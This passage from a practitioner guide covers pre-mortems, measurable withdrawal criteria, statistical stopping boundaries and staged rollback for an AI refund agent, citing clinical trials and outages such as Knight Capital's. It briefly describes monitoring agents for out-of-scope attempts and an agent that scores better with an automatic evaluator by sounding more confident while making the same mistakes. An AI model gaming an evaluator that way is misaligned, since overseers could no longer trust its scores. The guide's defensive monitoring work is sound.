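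The pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed better changes to the plan. They also found more of the serious problems that the original planners had missed, which the panel could check because the scenario came from a real case. This is the best evidence that the exercise helps people find problems that matter. Still, 101 people in teams of that size make only about 20 teams, or roughly ten for each method.

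Only the experiment with army cadets measured how well people then did the work. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 officer cadets attempted six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a short pre-mortem for half of the challenges and checked its plans in its usual way for the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams made better plans, got stuck on one idea less often, made fewer errors and took no longer overall. The Michigan thesis appears to describe the same experiment, with 52 cadets. The design was sensible because each team served as its own comparison. But cadets on a challenge course see their mistakes almost at once, while the shop might not see its wrong refusals for a month.

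EFCOG's guide has figures from real projects at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. In 39 pre-mortems, teams identified 1,232 risks, or 32 on average. Of 425 risks that later went into projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from the pre-mortem, and the other 26% came from a later review of each project activity. The pre-mortem came first, so all the obvious risks were attributed to it. The guide doesn't report how many of the risks came true. The risks added by the later review suggest that a team should go through an agent's tools and permissions one by one after the pre-mortem.

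### Using AI to find failures

A team could ask an AI model to join the pre-mortem. Recent experiments have tested AI help with other kinds of brainstorming about AI harms. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) held ten workshops with 54 people, some with AI help and some without. AI help improved the results of brainstorming about a companion chatbot, but made little difference for a system that allocates donated kidneys, where specialist knowledge matters more. Newer models may do better on specialist cases.

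Participants used the AI less while coming up with ideas than while grouping them and choosing remedies. Govers and colleagues recommend that the AI offer only hints in the early stage, and only when people get stuck, which fits well with the silent writing in Klein's method.

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, had language models play people with a stake in an AI system, such as users and regulators. Each simulated person suggested others whom the system might affect, and they passed ideas to one another through a network. The researchers then divided 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries into 11 teams. Some teams started from a list of risks written by AI practitioners, and the others from the simulation's list. The teams that used the simulation's list found more risks, particularly harms to society as a whole. This part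 of the study counted and sorted the risks but did not score their quality, a limitation it shares with the 1989 experiment.

For the refund agent, a model could usefully play a fraudster, an honest customer whose claim the agent has refused, and a clerk on a holiday weekend. The shop should not let the model fill in the table of chances and losses. *The pre-mortem*, a practitioner's guide, warns that a chatbot will readily rank the failures it has thought of, but its rankings are "invented, not measured." The shop's own figures are guesses too, but the clerk and the accountant can explain where they came from and correct them after a month of real refunds.

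### How pre-mortems go wrong

A senior person can spoil the exercise by speaking before the others have written their lists. If the product manager opens by saying his main worry is fraud, most of the lists will probably be about fraud. Klein still has the project manager read out the first reason, and McKinsey's *Premortems* describes a technology company where the project leader went first to show that honesty was safe. This can work because everyone has already written a list. It also depends on what the leader says, because "I cut the testing short" encourages people to be frank and "customers weren't ready for it" discourages them. To see whether people are holding back, the person running the meeting can collect the sheets afterwards and look for reasons that nobody read aloud. If there are many, the next session could use the written version from the tobacco study, in which people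 exchange ideas on paper.

People may also blame things they can't control, such as bad luck or the weather. Gandhi's participants did this more after a pre-mortem than after the other exercises. At the shop, the sign would be a list that blames fraudsters, couriers and the AI supplier but mentions none of the shop's own decisions. For each outside cause, the leader can ask what the shop did or failed to do. If the supplier changed the model, for example, the answer might be that the shop had no test to run after an update.

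More often, perhaps, the team makes a good list and then does nothing with it. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held pre-mortems early in a year-long project. The teams found an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies each. One of the main reasons was that their games were too complex, yet few teams scaled back their designs. Simplifying a game means giving up something the team wants, as does taking a tool away from an agent. The exercise has probably failed if, a week after the meeting, the plan is unchanged and no item has an owner and a date.

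A fixed launch date can also limit what a team is willing to find. Koller and Lovallo recommend holding the pre-mortem after the decision to go ahead, and don't intend it to change that decision. People then speak more freely, since they can't be accused of trying to kill the project. This is reasonable for many projects, but an agent that pays out money may need another month of testing, and the team has to be able to say so. When the date is fixed, a team tends to propose only remedies that fit into the time left, and to settle for monitoring problems that would take longer to solve.

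The shop can check for this beforehand by asking the product manager which findings would make him postpone the launch. If he can't name any, the team should still meet but spend most of the time on the size of the first release, the agent's permissions and the rollback criteria, which it can still change.

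## Writing a criterion that can be measured

The shop's sample criterion counts wrong refunds, so it doesn't catch wrong refusals after an update by the supplier, which were the costliest failure the team could quantify. To write a criterion for wrong refusals, the team first needs a way to detect them, which it can get by having the clerk reread each day's refusals as well as the refunds.

Suppose tests suggest about one wrong refusal a day, and the failure would add ten. The team could then write:

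> If the clerk finds five or more wrong refusals among one day's requests, the customer-service manager on duty returns all refund requests to staff within 30 minutes. This criterion applies while the agent handles 100 requests a day. It expires on 31 March, and the agent may not run after that date until the manager signs a new one.

The shop would almost certainly notice the fault on its first day instead of its thirtieth. By the team's estimates, that cuts the expected loss from $3,600 to $120, though it takes some of the clerk's time.

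### The parts of a criterion

Like the sample criterion for wrong refunds, this one has a signal, a threshold, a window, an action, an owner and a deadline. It also has an expiry date, without which a threshold set for 100 requests a day could still apply at 2,000. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) gives a statistical reason for renewal, which is that once a system's behaviour has changed, its owners may have to suspend old guarantees and rebuild them on new data. The agent should stop when the date passes, because if only the criterion lapses, the agent will keep running without a limit.

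A criterion should specify the action as carefully as the threshold. "Roll back" could mean returning to yesterday's version, which may be just as faulty. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends naming a version that has proved stable, since the previous one might have gone live only an hour earlier. The criterion should also state the action's scope. *Who is a ‘healthy subject’?*, a consensus paper on early drug trials, calls for stopping rules for the whole trial, for a group of participants and for an individual. The shop could similarly block one customer, hand one type of claim to staff, or withdraw the agent.

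Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a model policy for ordinary software, contains most of these parts. It sets a target that 99.9% of requests succeed, so a service with a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 times. This allowance is its error budget. If the service exceeds the budget, the team halts all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. The policy lists causes, such as a company-wide network failure, that excuse the team from spending its time on reliability. Disagreements about the calculation go to the chief technology officer, and the policy has a review date a year later. The route for disagreements is worth copying, because somebody will probably argue that the fifth wrong refusal doesn't count.

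### Single events, rates and missing signals

If a failure is severe enough, a single occurrence can be the threshold for stopping. *STEM-PD trial protocol* describes the first human trial of a treatment that transplants cells grown from human embryonic stem cells into the brain. One serious adverse event that is even possibly related to the cells halts further transplants, and the trial teams must justify a restart in a formal decision. The threshold can also vary with severity. In *A phase 1, single-center, randomized, dose finding study to evaluate the safety*, a trial of a COVID-19 vaccine, vaccination stops after one grade 4 reaction or two of the less severe grade 3 reactions.

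A single-event trigger suits failures that are very harmful, hard to reverse, or a sign that a safeguard has broken. It works only if the event almost never happens in normal use. The event can also be an attempt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a spike in out-of-scope attempts among the conditions that can halt an agent. If the refund agent tries to edit a customer's password and the system blocks it, the shop gets a warning before any harm is done.

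Other failures are part of normal work, so the criterion for them needs a rate. Because a rate means little when there are few cases, *Low-dose interleukin 2 for the reduction of vascular inflammation*, a heart-disease trial, uses a count first. The trial halts if there are three serious or severe reactions among the first ten patients, and after that it halts if 30% of patients have one.

Ready-made rates can be misleading for a small release. Microsoft's *Automate rollback procedures* lists typical triggers for AI agents, including an error rate more than twice the baseline. The refund agent's baseline is one wrong refund a day, so three in a day would meet that trigger. By chance alone, that would happen about once every 12 days. Three of the four triggers on Microsoft's list concern technical faults, such as slow responses and badly formatted output. Only the fourth, a fall in the agent's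 score on a set of test cases, would detect that the agent was paying the wrong people, and it has the slowest response time, at four to six hours.

The last kind of trigger is a missing signal. If the clerk is ill for a week, the shop will find no wrong refunds, just as it would if the agent had made no mistakes. A criterion can prevent this confusion by counting a missing check as a failure. If nobody has finished checking yesterday's requests by noon, the agent stops paying until somebody has. A fall in good events can also reveal a fault that produces no error reports. Netflix counts how often a film starts successfully after a viewer presses play. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a faulty update that stopped films from playing on several kinds of device, which a drop in successful starts revealed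 within about 11 seconds.

The five failures that the shop ranked need different kinds:

| Failure | Kind of trigger | What would trigger a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Payments go out after a shutdown | Single event | Any payment after the manager has switched the agent off |
| Wrong refusals | Rate | Five in a day |
| False claims about parcels | Rate | Ten claims about missing parcels in a day |
| Refunds to an impostor's card | Single event | A refund to a card that the agent changed in the same conversation |
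| Whole order refunded for one item | Rate | Counted with the other wrong refunds |

In the first row, the manager has already used the switch, so the action has to be stronger, such as asking the bank to block the account. All five rows depend on a person or system watching, so each needs a missing-signal rule.

### Choosing a threshold and a window

The first release handles 500 requests in five days. If every request ends in a refund and 1% of refunds are wrong, the clerk should find about 5 wrong refunds. If a fault has raised the rate to 3%, she should find about 15. Both counts will vary by chance, so any threshold between them will sometimes lead to the wrong decision.

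The Poisson distribution gives the chances. If events occur independently and the average number is λ, the chance of exactly *k* events is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. Adding up these chances for every count at or above a threshold gives the following:

| Withdraw at | False alarm in one five-day window | Chance of catching a 3% rate | At least one false alarm in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 13% | 98% | 92% |
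| 10 or more | 3% | 93% | 44% |
| 12 or more | 0.5% | 82% | 9% |

Ten looks like a sensible choice. It gives a 44% chance of a false alarm in three months, but a false alarm in the first release costs only about $400 in overtime. The last column assumes 18 separate windows.

The original rule, five wrong refunds in one day, would catch a 3% rate within five days only 64% of the time, but it catches severe faults sooner. If a fault caused an average of ten wrong refunds a day, the rule would have a 97% chance of catching it on the first day, while a manager who waited for the five-day total would lose four more days. The shop should use both rules, which together give a false alarm in at most 5% of five-day windows.

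Neither rule reliably detects a small change. If the error rate only doubles, to 2%, the five-day rule misses it nearly half the time. A 20-day window with a threshold of 30 would catch it about 96% of the time, with a false-alarm chance of about 2%. The shop can accept the longer wait because the extra wrong refunds come to about $60 a day.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends a similar mix for software. An engineer gets an urgent alert if a service uses 2% of its monthly error budget in an hour or 5% in six hours, and an ordinary work ticket if it uses 10% in three days. Google advises against requiring the error rate to stay high for some time before anybody acts. In its example, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten. An alert that requires ten bad minutes in a row never fires, because each good spell resets the count. A rule of "three bad days in a row" would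 have the same weakness at the shop.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but errors caused by fraud are not. One customer who sends six false claims in one day could trigger a withdrawal even though blocking that customer would be enough. Counting affected customers instead of refunds prevents this, but it doesn't help when a group of fraudsters share a method.

Google suggests adding artificial requests when real ones are few. The shop could send 50 invented claims a day, with known right answers, to a test copy of the agent and learn of a bad update within hours. It would still need to count real cases separately, since successful tests can hide failures that only real customers cause.

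### Looking at the results more than once

The figures in the table are for a manager who looks at the total once, at the end of the fifth day. In practice she will probably look every afternoon, and each look is another chance for a false alarm.

Repeating a test as data come in makes a false result more likely. Suppose a medical trial compares two equally good treatments with a test that would find a difference by chance 5% of the time. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, shows that applying the test twice during the trial raises the chance of at least one false result to 8%. The chance is 14% with five looks and 19% with ten, and a false result is certain with enough looks. Pocock's survey of cancer trials found that 33 of 40 teams looked at their results along the way, yet 22 of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules had none. Lindon and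 colleagues saw developers at Netflix repeat tests designed for a single use, hoping to find faults sooner. They warn that the resulting false alarms can erode trust in the tests.

A team that checks its data repeatedly can keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5% by using a stopping boundary, which is a set of stricter thresholds for the individual looks. The team has to decide beforehand how many times it will look. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares the common boundaries for five looks. Pocock's boundary uses the same threshold at every look, about 1.6%. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is extremely strict at first, when there is little data, and relaxes to about 4% at the last look.

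Pocock tried his boundary on a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, tumours had shrunk in 53% of patients on one combination and 34% on the other. This difference would have been significant at the 5% level in a single test, but it did not meet the stricter level for five looks. He judged the result interesting but inconclusive.

Pocock's version is probably the better choice for withdrawing an agent, because an owner wants to be able to stop early. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, a trial of chloroquine and other drugs, used a Pocock boundary for harm and an O'Brien–Fleming boundary for benefit. At the first look, evidence of harm had to be 2.37 standard errors from no difference, and evidence of benefit 4.33. The researchers accepted weaker evidence of harm because they were not trying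 to prove it definitively. The shop could likewise use a Pocock boundary to withdraw the agent and an O'Brien–Fleming boundary to widen its release ahead of schedule.

With Pocock's level, the manager would withdraw the agent if the running total of wrong refunds reached 5 on the first day, 7 by the second, 8 by the third, 10 by the fourth or 11 by the fifth. The chance of a false alarm over the five days is at most about 4%. She can act on a sudden fault at once, and she no longer needs separate daily and five-day rules. Checking early usually increases the required sample only slightly. In a simulation of website tests, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that adding one early look with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries raised the largest sample needed from 500 to between 502 and 519.

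Newer methods let people check the results as often as they like. *E-valuator* (2025) tests an AI agent's work after every step to predict whether the agent will fail, and keeps the false alarm rate under a chosen limit. Such tests keep a running ratio of how well two explanations fit the data, which for the refund agent could be error rates of 3% and 1%. Each wrong refund triples the ratio, and each day's 100 requests divide it by about 7.4. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that the alarm threshold is one divided by the acceptable chance of a false alarm, so a 5% chance gives a threshold of 20. If the true error rate is 1%, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

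If the rate were 3% from the start, this rule would catch it in about four days on average. But after 30 good days the ratio is so low that a new fault would take more than three weeks to push it up to 20. The shop can shorten this delay by restarting the calculation regularly, but this causes more false alarms. Xie describes the general problem of monitoring language models after release as this trade-off between false alarms and delay.

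### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose the shop fears that the agent will reveal one customer's address to another. Finding no cases in 500 requests is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

If the true chance of a leak is *p* per request, the chance of 500 requests without one is (1 − *p*)^500. This is 5% when *p* is about 0.6%, so 500 requests without a leak can't rule out rates below 0.6% with 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/*n* after *n* cases without an event. At the full volume of 2,000 requests a day, a rate of 0.6% would mean 12 leaks a day.

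The shop would need 30,000 clean requests to bring the limit down to one in 10,000. That would take 300 days in the first release or 15 days at full scale, when any leaks would already be reaching customers. This sum is worth doing before launch. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* did it for a painkiller at the planning stage, calculating that if none of 1,250 patients had a liver problem, the true rate was probably below 2.4 per 1,000.

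*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for harm before treating a count of zero as reassuring. If the clerk checks only names and amounts, she could miss a leaked address in every conversation. So for rare and serious failures, the shop can't rely on a good first release. It needs a trigger that fires after a single event and, where possible, an agent that can't see other customers' addresses.

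### What a false alarm is worth

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what they cost. Suppose that at full scale a day without the agent costs $2,000 in overtime and late refunds, and an undetected fault would cost $20,000 before the shop found it some other way. The $20,000 is roughly what eight days at a 3% error rate would add to the usual losses.

If the chance of a fault is *p*, carrying on costs $20,000 × *p* on average, while stopping for a day to check costs $2,000 whether or not there is a fault. These costs are equal when *p* is 10%, so the manager should stop once a fault is more than 10% likely. Many managers would find this hard to accept on the day, because up to nine in ten stops at that level would be false alarms.

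To turn 10% into a count, the team also has to guess how likely a fault was before anybody looked. Suppose the clerk checks a random sample of 500 refunds, and the team thinks there is a 5% chance that the error rate has risen from 1% to 3%. Finding 9 wrong refunds leaves that chance at about 5%, and finding 10 raises it to 12%, so the threshold should be 10 wrong refunds. Just after a supplier update, the team might start from 30% instead, and then 8 would be enough.

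The cost of a stop also depends on its length. If the engineers need three days to find out whether anything is wrong, the stop costs $6,000, the manager should wait until a fault is 30% likely, and the threshold rises to 12. Google Cloud (2018) also warns that when a company freezes releases but its developers keep working, the changes pile up and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable once the freeze ends. The same could happen if engineers kept improving the refund agent while it was off. A smaller step can be justified at a lower probability. If sending refunds above $100 to staff costs $800 a day and would prevent half the loss, it is worth doing once a fault is 8% likely.

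The rule depends on accurate cost estimates, and people tend to leave out costs that fall on somebody else. The customer-service manager pays for overtime, but fraud losses appear in another department's accounts, and customers bear most of the harm from a leaked address. The team should involve someone from accounts and agree on the figures before launch. It should keep a single-event trigger for harms it can't reasonably price.

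### How criteria fail

Vague wording is the easiest fault to find. Two people could interpret "Withdraw the agent if complaints become common" differently. A European guideline on drug leaflets defined five verbal levels of risk, from "very rare" (under 0.01% of people) to "very common" (over 10%). In four studies with more than 750 people, *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* found that such words led readers to grossly overestimate the risks.

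A criterion needs a definition of what to count as well as a number. For example, the team has to decide whether a refund to a loyal customer who is one day past the deadline counts as wrong. It can have two clerks separately label the same 50 old cases and rewrite the definition until they mostly agree. The team should also decide whether uncertain cases count. The stem-cell trial stops for an event that is only possibly related to the treatment. The vaccine trial requires that the event have no other plausible cause, which is easier to get around because someone who wants to continue can nearly always suggest another cause.

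A criterion can also fail because the team improves the number without improving the agent. The engineers could lower the count of wrong refunds by having the agent pass every difficult claim to staff. They may not mean to cheat, since the added caution looks like progress. Adding a limit on the share of requests the agent passes to staff would expose this. It also helps if the clerk who does the counting doesn't report to the product manager.

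Automated scoring has a similar weakness. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, notes that an update may change an agent's style in ways that affect the automatic evaluator. A refund agent that learned to explain its decisions more confidently could score better while making the same mistakes. Lonkar recommends checking the evaluator against a trusted procedure, such as human review, for every new version. He also recommends testing on cases the developers have not used, because cases are no longer a fair test once developers have adjusted the agent in response to the results. His evidence is mathematical and includes a simulation, so how much this extra checking would help with a real agent is still unknown.

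Some harm appears too late to be counted in the window. By the time the courier's records show that a claim about a parcel was false, the agent has handled another 500 requests. Cancer trials have the same problem. Pocock notes that if doctors must wait three months to see whether a tumour shrinks, each analysis is delayed by three months and more patients enter the trial in the meantime.

An earlier signal can help, even if it is less exact. The clerk can't tell false claims from true ones on the first day, but she can count the total. The shop estimates that the fraud would cost $1,200 a day, or 20 extra claims. If three customers a day normally report a missing parcel, a threshold of ten claims a day would almost certainly catch the fraud on the first day and give a false alarm about once in 900 days. A bad day for the courier could still trigger it, so the right action is to hold those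 claims for a person to review and leave the rest of the agent running.

Finally, people move thresholds once they have seen the data. After ten wrong refunds, somebody points out that two were borderline and one was the courier's fault, and the shop raises the limit to 12. Each argument may be reasonable, but nobody looks as hard for wrong refunds that the clerk missed. Lonkar requires developers to fix their margins before they see any test results. For a live agent, the shop can delay any change to the criterion until the next window and keep the old version with its date.

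Clinical trials are less rigid than this suggests. Ciolino and colleagues say that stopping boundaries should generally guide an outside monitoring board, not bind it, because the board also weighs everything else it knows about the trial. But the board's members didn't design the treatment. A shop has no such independent board, so it would be safer to let nobody keep the agent running once it reaches the threshold.

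## Staged release and automatic rollback in software

Large software companies often automate the decision to withdraw a new version of a product. In a staged release, engineers first give the new version to a small share of users, then extend it to more users only if checks pass. If a check fails, a program can restore the old version without human approval. Companies concentrate these checks on releases because their own changes cause most of their outages. Thurgood puts the share at roughly 70%, and Slack's *Deploy Safety* (2025) gives 73% for incidents that affected users of its messaging service.

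### From a few users to all of them

Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the usual procedure for staged releases. Canarying is named after the canaries that miners carried to detect gas, which affected the birds before it affected people.

1. Engineers install the new version on a small part of the system, the canary, and send it perhaps 5% of all requests. The old version, the control, handles the rest.
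2. They wait until the canary has handled a representative sample of requests.
3. A program compares the canary with the control on a few measures, such as the share of requests that fail.
4. If the canary is clearly worse, the program restores the old version or calls an engineer. If the two are similar, the canary gets a larger share of requests and the comparison starts again.

Both versions have to run at the same time. A team that replaces the old version and then compares this week with last week can't tell whether a change came from the release or from different demand. At the shop, returns jump after Christmas and wrong refunds rise with them. Wrong refunds could then exceed a fixed threshold even though the new version is fine, while a comparison would show the same rise in both groups. Google also recommends keeping fixed limits, because the two versions share other systems and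 can go wrong together.

Staging limits the damage from a faulty version in proportion to the share of requests it receives. In Google's example, a version that fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of traffic causes 1% of all requests to fail. Google counts those failures against the service's error budget. Thurgood's example service receives a million requests in four weeks, or about 1,490 an hour, and its budget allows 1,000 of them to fail. Suppose a new version fails every request and engineers need an hour to remove it. A full release would use about 150% of the budget, while a 5% canary would use about 7%. Under Thurgood's policy, the team must hold a review and fix the cause if one incident uses more than 20% of the budget.

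Google Cloud recommends measuring the error budget over a rolling period, so that the response to an outage depends less on its date. If the budget reset each month, a team that caused an outage on the 30th could resume releases two days later.

Companies differ in how long they wait between steps. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the software blogger paddo (2026) writes that Amazon starts with one machine, moves to a small region and then to larger ones, and takes most of a week to reach everywhere. The web-hosting company Vercel releases to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. Amazon also waits for a minimum amount of use, since time alone isn't enough if few people use the new version. Graphite quotes an example in which the minimum is 100 requests to one function.

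For slow work, Google advises running the canary for at least as long as one piece of work takes. The shop takes five days to learn whether a missing-parcel claim was false, so counting false claims could not reveal that failure within a six-hour stage.

Netflix uses statistical tests for the comparison, like the one that exposed its film-playing fault. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared program that makes such comparisons for teams at Google. Google suggests ranking measures by how well they reveal problems that users would notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen. Memory use, for example, can rise without affecting users, so checking it would mostly add false alarms.

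### Installing a version without showing it to anyone

Engineers can install new code on every machine without making it available to customers by putting it behind a feature flag, a setting that determines whether the code runs. AWS describes installing the software with the feature off, then turning it on for a few customers or for everybody. If the feature causes trouble, the engineers turn it off and leave the software installed.

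Switching off one feature with a flag is often safer than rolling back a whole release. A release may contain many people's changes, and a rollback removes all of them, including fixes. *You Can't Have a Rollback Button* argues for off switches and gradual rollouts partly because an engineer can check one flag by eye but would have to examine every change before undoing a whole release. Small releases also help because each contains little to undo. Intercom's *The safety of speed* (2026) reports about 180 releases per working day.

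A kill switch can work the same way as a flag, but adding one during an outage requires a new release (paddo). Flags can also cause outages, so AWS (2021) puts flag changes through the same staged release and automatic rollback as code changes.

The shop could install the refund agent with its ability to pay refunds switched off. The agent would read real requests and record what it would have done, while clerks answered the customers. Google calls this traffic teeing, which means copying real requests to a new version and discarding its answers. This is an easy way to find obvious mistakes, but it works less well for conversations. If the agent would have asked a different question from the clerk's, the customer's next message is still a reply to the clerk, so it no longer tests the agent properly.

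### How much it helps

In a letter from its founders, the payments company Stripe (2023) reports that it released its core payment software 5,978 times in 2022, about 16 times a day. Its systems automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases (18%) because they failed its acceptance criteria. Stripe also reports that its payment service is more than 99.999% reliable, which allows about five minutes of failure a year.

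These numbers show that a company can withdraw its own work three times a day and still run a reliable service. Nobody has to call a meeting or admit a mistake to the board. If people persist with failing projects partly to protect their reputations, as Mattei found, making withdrawal routine should remove some of the pressure to continue.

The figures don't show how much harm the rollbacks prevented. As paddo notes, Stripe never said how many of the 1,100 were false alarms. There could be many. Stripe was checking each release against 55,000 measures by 2023, according to a1engineering's *Highlights from Stripe's annual 2023 letter*. If each measure had an independent one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the checks would reject 42% of good releases. Real measures overlap, so the true rate may be much lower. For Stripe, a false alarm probably leads to little more than another attempt later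 in the day.

Slack has published a before-and-after comparison of its programme to make releases safer, which began in mid-2023. It counted the hours during which its own changes caused serious problems for customers. The total peaked between February and April 2024 and had fallen by 90% by January 2025. During the peak quarter, Slack already had automatic alerts for its main system, but staff had to roll back changes themselves. The sharp drop came after Slack introduced automatic rollback in April.

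The timing suggests that automation helped, though the 90% fall probably overstates its effect. Slack measured the fall from its worst quarter, and some of it would probably have happened anyway. The figures had also improved once before, when staff had only told engineers about the programme. Several other projects were running at the same time.

Engineers at Slack put off using the new rollback tools because they feared making an incident worse, even after colleagues had told them the tools were safer. Slack had to train some groups more than once, and it recommends using the tools often so that they are familiar in an emergency. The shop's manager may hesitate in the same way if she has never used the kill switch before a real fraud.

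Other evidence is weaker. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich of Waze and Chamley of Google Cloud, reports an estimate by Waze, a navigation company, that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Google helped to build the release tool that Waze uses. In the long-running DORA surveys, software professionals report how often their teams release, how many releases fail and how quickly they recover. Such self-reports can show that good practices and good results are correlated, but not whether staged release makes teams reliable or reliable teams adopt it.

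A better test would give automatic rollback to a random half of a company's services and compare them with the rest, but none of these figures comes from such a test. The case for a small first step holds without one, because a fault that reaches 5% of users does less damage than the same fault at full release. It is less certain how many bad versions the comparisons catch and how many good ones they reject.

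### Knight Capital's rollback

Google's rule to roll back first and diagnose afterwards assumes that the old version is safe. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, describes a case in which the old version was unsafe. Knight was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares.

Knight was preparing for a new stock-exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August 2012. From 27 July it installed new code in stages on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and used a counter to stop when the order was complete. In 2005 engineers had moved the counter without retesting Power Peg. The new code reused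 the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which now had nothing to stop it. Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which reactivated Power Peg there too and made the losses grow faster. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

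Knight installed the new code in stages, but live trading under the programme began for all eligible customers at once, so Knight had no small group in which to discover the fault first.

From about 8 o'clock that morning, 97 automatic e-mails mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. Knight also had the threshold for a rollback criterion but hadn't attached an action to it. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but going over it didn't stop any orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit.

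It also had no written procedure for such an emergency. The SEC concluded that the engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the servers would have stopped the orders whichever version was at fault.

### Cloudflare and Azure

Two outages in autumn 2025 began with changes that a staged release of code did not catch. According to paddo, one began on 18 November at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, when a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows. Cloudflare used the results to build a bot-detection file, which became too large for the software that read it. The software crashed, and the outage lasted nearly six hours. Cloudflare's chief executive called it the company's worst since 2019.

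The fault was in the code, but a data file triggered it, and the file reached the network by a route that the checks on new code didn't cover. Cloudflare has since said it will check the files it generates as strictly as files from its users. It also plans to add more kill switches.

Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that delivers websites, used staged release and kept a copy of settings that had worked, but it still had an outage of eight and a half hours. On 29 October, two versions of its control system processed a customer's valid settings and together produced a result that triggered a hidden bug. Microsoft had no test that covered both versions at once.

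AWS describes a similar gap in its own tests. One test environment had a single server for each service, so the old and new versions never ran together there, and a change that passed every test then caused errors in production. Staged release makes this gap more important because it keeps two versions running together for hours or days.

### Versions of an AI agent

An AI agent's behaviour can change without any change to its code. The shop's refund agent depends on a prompt (the written instructions it receives with each request), a supplier's model, permission to use certain tools, and saved notes about past customers, so a rollback may need to restore all four.

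| Part | A change that needs a new version | How a return to the old version can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Someone adds "be generous to loyal customers" | The old prompt doesn't cover a tool that engineers have added since |
| Model | The supplier releases an update | The supplier no longer offers the old model |
| Tool permissions | An engineer lets the agent edit card details | The permission stays in place after the old prompt returns |
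| Memory | The agent starts saving notes on each customer | The old version relies on notes that the faulty one wrote |

AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* recommends giving each complete set of an agent's parts one identifier. It also recommends testing how the agent behaves with each new set, such as whether it completes tasks and chooses the right tools, before a staged release with automatic rollback. Teams should also trigger a rollback deliberately to check that it works. AWS rates the risk of skipping these practices as "high".

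According to paddo, most teams don't put any of their prompt or model changes through comparable checks. Anthropic first promised gradual rollouts in April 2026, and only for some changes, after three earlier changes had made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse.

An agent's memory causes a rollback problem that AWS also handles in ordinary software. If a new version starts compressing the data it saves, the old version can't read that data after a rollback. AWS avoids this by making the change in two releases. The first can read both formats but still writes the old one. The second, usually released a few days later, writes the new format. Engineers can then safely roll back one release at any time.

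That solves the format problem, but the content can still be wrong. Suppose a faulty version of the refund agent notes that a customer "never needs to show proof". The old version can read this note and may act on it. AWS recommends storing a version number with saved data so that programs can read it correctly. If the shop labels each note with the agent version that wrote it, staff can also find and remove the notes from a bad release.

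An agent's answers can vary from run to run, so a version that handles a request correctly once may get it wrong the next time. If the agent mishandles a certain kind of claim 10% of the time, a single test will miss the fault nine times out of ten. Running the same test 30 times would give a 96% chance of catching it.

If the shop assigns each request to a version at random, a customer whom the new version refuses can ask again and reach the old one, so it is better to assign each customer to one version for the whole stage.

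The supplier's model is the hardest part to control. If the supplier updates it without changing its name, the canary and the control both change on the same day, so comparing them won't reveal a fault introduced by the update. A fixed threshold, such as five wrong refusals in a day, still could. The shop should use a dated version that the supplier promises not to change, if one is offered.

The supplier may eventually retire the dated version too. The shop could then restore its old prompt, but nobody would have tested that prompt with the replacement model. Power Peg similarly worked until engineers changed the system around it. The shop should retest the version it plans to return to, perhaps once a month, and record the model's retirement date in the rollback criterion. If no other version has proved reliable by that date, the only safe rollback is to hand the requests to staff, so the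 shop needs enough staff to handle them.

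## Planning the response: stopping, undoing and restarting an agent

When a trigger fires at the shop, the manager has 30 minutes to act, and the agent may already have paid people who weren't owed a refund. The response plan must cover how much of the agent she switches off, who takes over its work, and how the shop gets its money back. These choices are hardest after the full release, when the agent handles 2,000 requests a day, or about 83 an hour, and most of the refund staff have moved to other jobs.

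### Responses from mild to severe

O'Brien and colleagues recommend restrictions that fit the particular incident, because these do less harm to people who depend on the system than a shutdown does. The shop's plan could give the manager five options:

| Response | When it fits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
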